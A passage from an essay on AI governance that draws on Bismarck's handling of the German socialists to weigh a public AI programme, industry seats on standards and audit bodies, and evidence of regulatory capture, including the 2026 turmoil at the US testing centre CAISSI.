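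But the Act's early record is discouraging. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who complained that the Labor Department had read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress widened the law in 2010. In any case, people who bought shares in a fast-growing company are unlikely to support a government that wants the company to wait.

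### Public AI as a rival programme

Bismarck also tried to take over part of the socialists' programme. A government could do something similar by building its own AI models and offering the public what the developers promise. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposed federally funded models as a public service. It compared them to a public option in health care, a government plan offered alongside private ones, so private developers could continue to operate.

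A good public model might make the race less intense. If it took half the customers and so halved the prize, a developer that waited a month while others continued would lose about $800 million, instead of the $1.6 billion in the earlier example. The government would also employ people who knew how to build and test a large model, so it would depend less on the developers than the Tennessee Valley Authority did on the agricultural colleges.

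The main objection is that a public model would have to be nearly as good as the private ones to attract so many customers. The government would then be another competitor in the race, and might cut corners to keep up. Even if a public laboratory needed only a tenth of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning in July 2026, it would cost $10 billion a year, fifty times the most that their two Pentagon awards could pay in a year. The laboratory would probably buy its chips from Nvidia and recruit its staff from the companies it was meant to restrain.

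A government that built AI and also regulated it would face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission. The German experience also suggests a political risk that voters may treat a government's version of a rival's programme as a poor copy.

A smaller public programme could avoid most of these problems. The government could build models good enough for research and its agencies' routine work, and use them to train its own testers. But the programme would take few customers from the developers, so it would not slow the race. Its benefit would be better inspection, which has little to do with Bismarck's tactic of taking over a rival's policies.

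### Seats on audit and standards bodies

Socialists won posts in the insurance funds, which may have made their party more cautious. This suggests a slower way to gain safety cooperation from AI developers. Engineers who spent years on a standards committee might come to see its rules as partly their own and defend them when colleagues wanted to hurry.

Europe already gives companies such a role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into specific duties, more so than earlier European product rules did. Industry has a substantial part in shaping both the standards and the codes, and companies keep considerable discretion over how they comply.

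But the German socialists took decades to become more moderate, and the posts were only one of several possible causes. In September 2026 Amodei feared that dangerous AI agents might be 6 to 12 months away. If he was even roughly right, committee work that changed developers as slowly as the socialists changed would take effect far too late.

Serving on a sickness fund's board may also have moderated socialists because they had to answer to workers who wanted a doctor and their sick pay on time, which made practical work hard to neglect. An engineer on a standards committee answers to an employer who wants to release a model, so a seat there could leave the engineer as impatient to release it as before.

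The committee could also change more than the company does. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) considers a scheme in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies and the government oversees the regulators. Officials might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that regulators who sell their services to AI companies may help them cheat on the government's goals.

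The auditors in the Joint Commitment pose the same risk, since each company appoints its own. Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year from a developer and finds a problem that would delay the developer's next model. If the auditor reports the problem, it may lose the contract to a more lenient one. A government could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to every developer.

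### How much influence companies have over regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules, or influences the agency that enforces them, to serve its own interests. There is plenty of evidence that AI companies try to do this, but much less about how far they succeed.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on, as a way companies influence policy. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine control of information. The experts mainly worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. These figures count what experts noticed, so they are better evidence of which methods companies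 use than of how well those methods work.

Birhane and colleagues found 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles and sorted them into 27 types. They found ten cases of the "revolving door" between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four cases, officials kept a stake in a company while in public office. Birhane and colleagues also cite a report that successive drafts weakened the European code of practice until its protections for human rights became optional. The code may be easier to withdraw than other benefits, but companies had a chance to soften it before they signed.

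The total of 249 is not a good measure of capture. Birhane and colleagues counted companies that broke copyright or privacy law and companies that exaggerated what their products could do, neither of which requires influence over a regulator. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that experts had gathered on the problem. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles but only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found by a systematic search. Two people labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35, though they later settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

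Companies also lose some of these contests. The Trump administration dismissed their request for an antitrust exemption, and the General Services Administration imposed its data clause over their objections. Safety was not the priority in either decision, but both show that officials will refuse the industry when they see a reason to.

The American testing centre, CAISSI, seems to have come under more pressure from politicians than from companies. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross,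 the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Political control of this kind differs from capture by industry, and the White House could use it to be stricter with developers as well as more lenient. But political control could also make capture easier. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's complaints changed a finding. A small staff with little research of its own also has to rely more on what developers choose to tell it.
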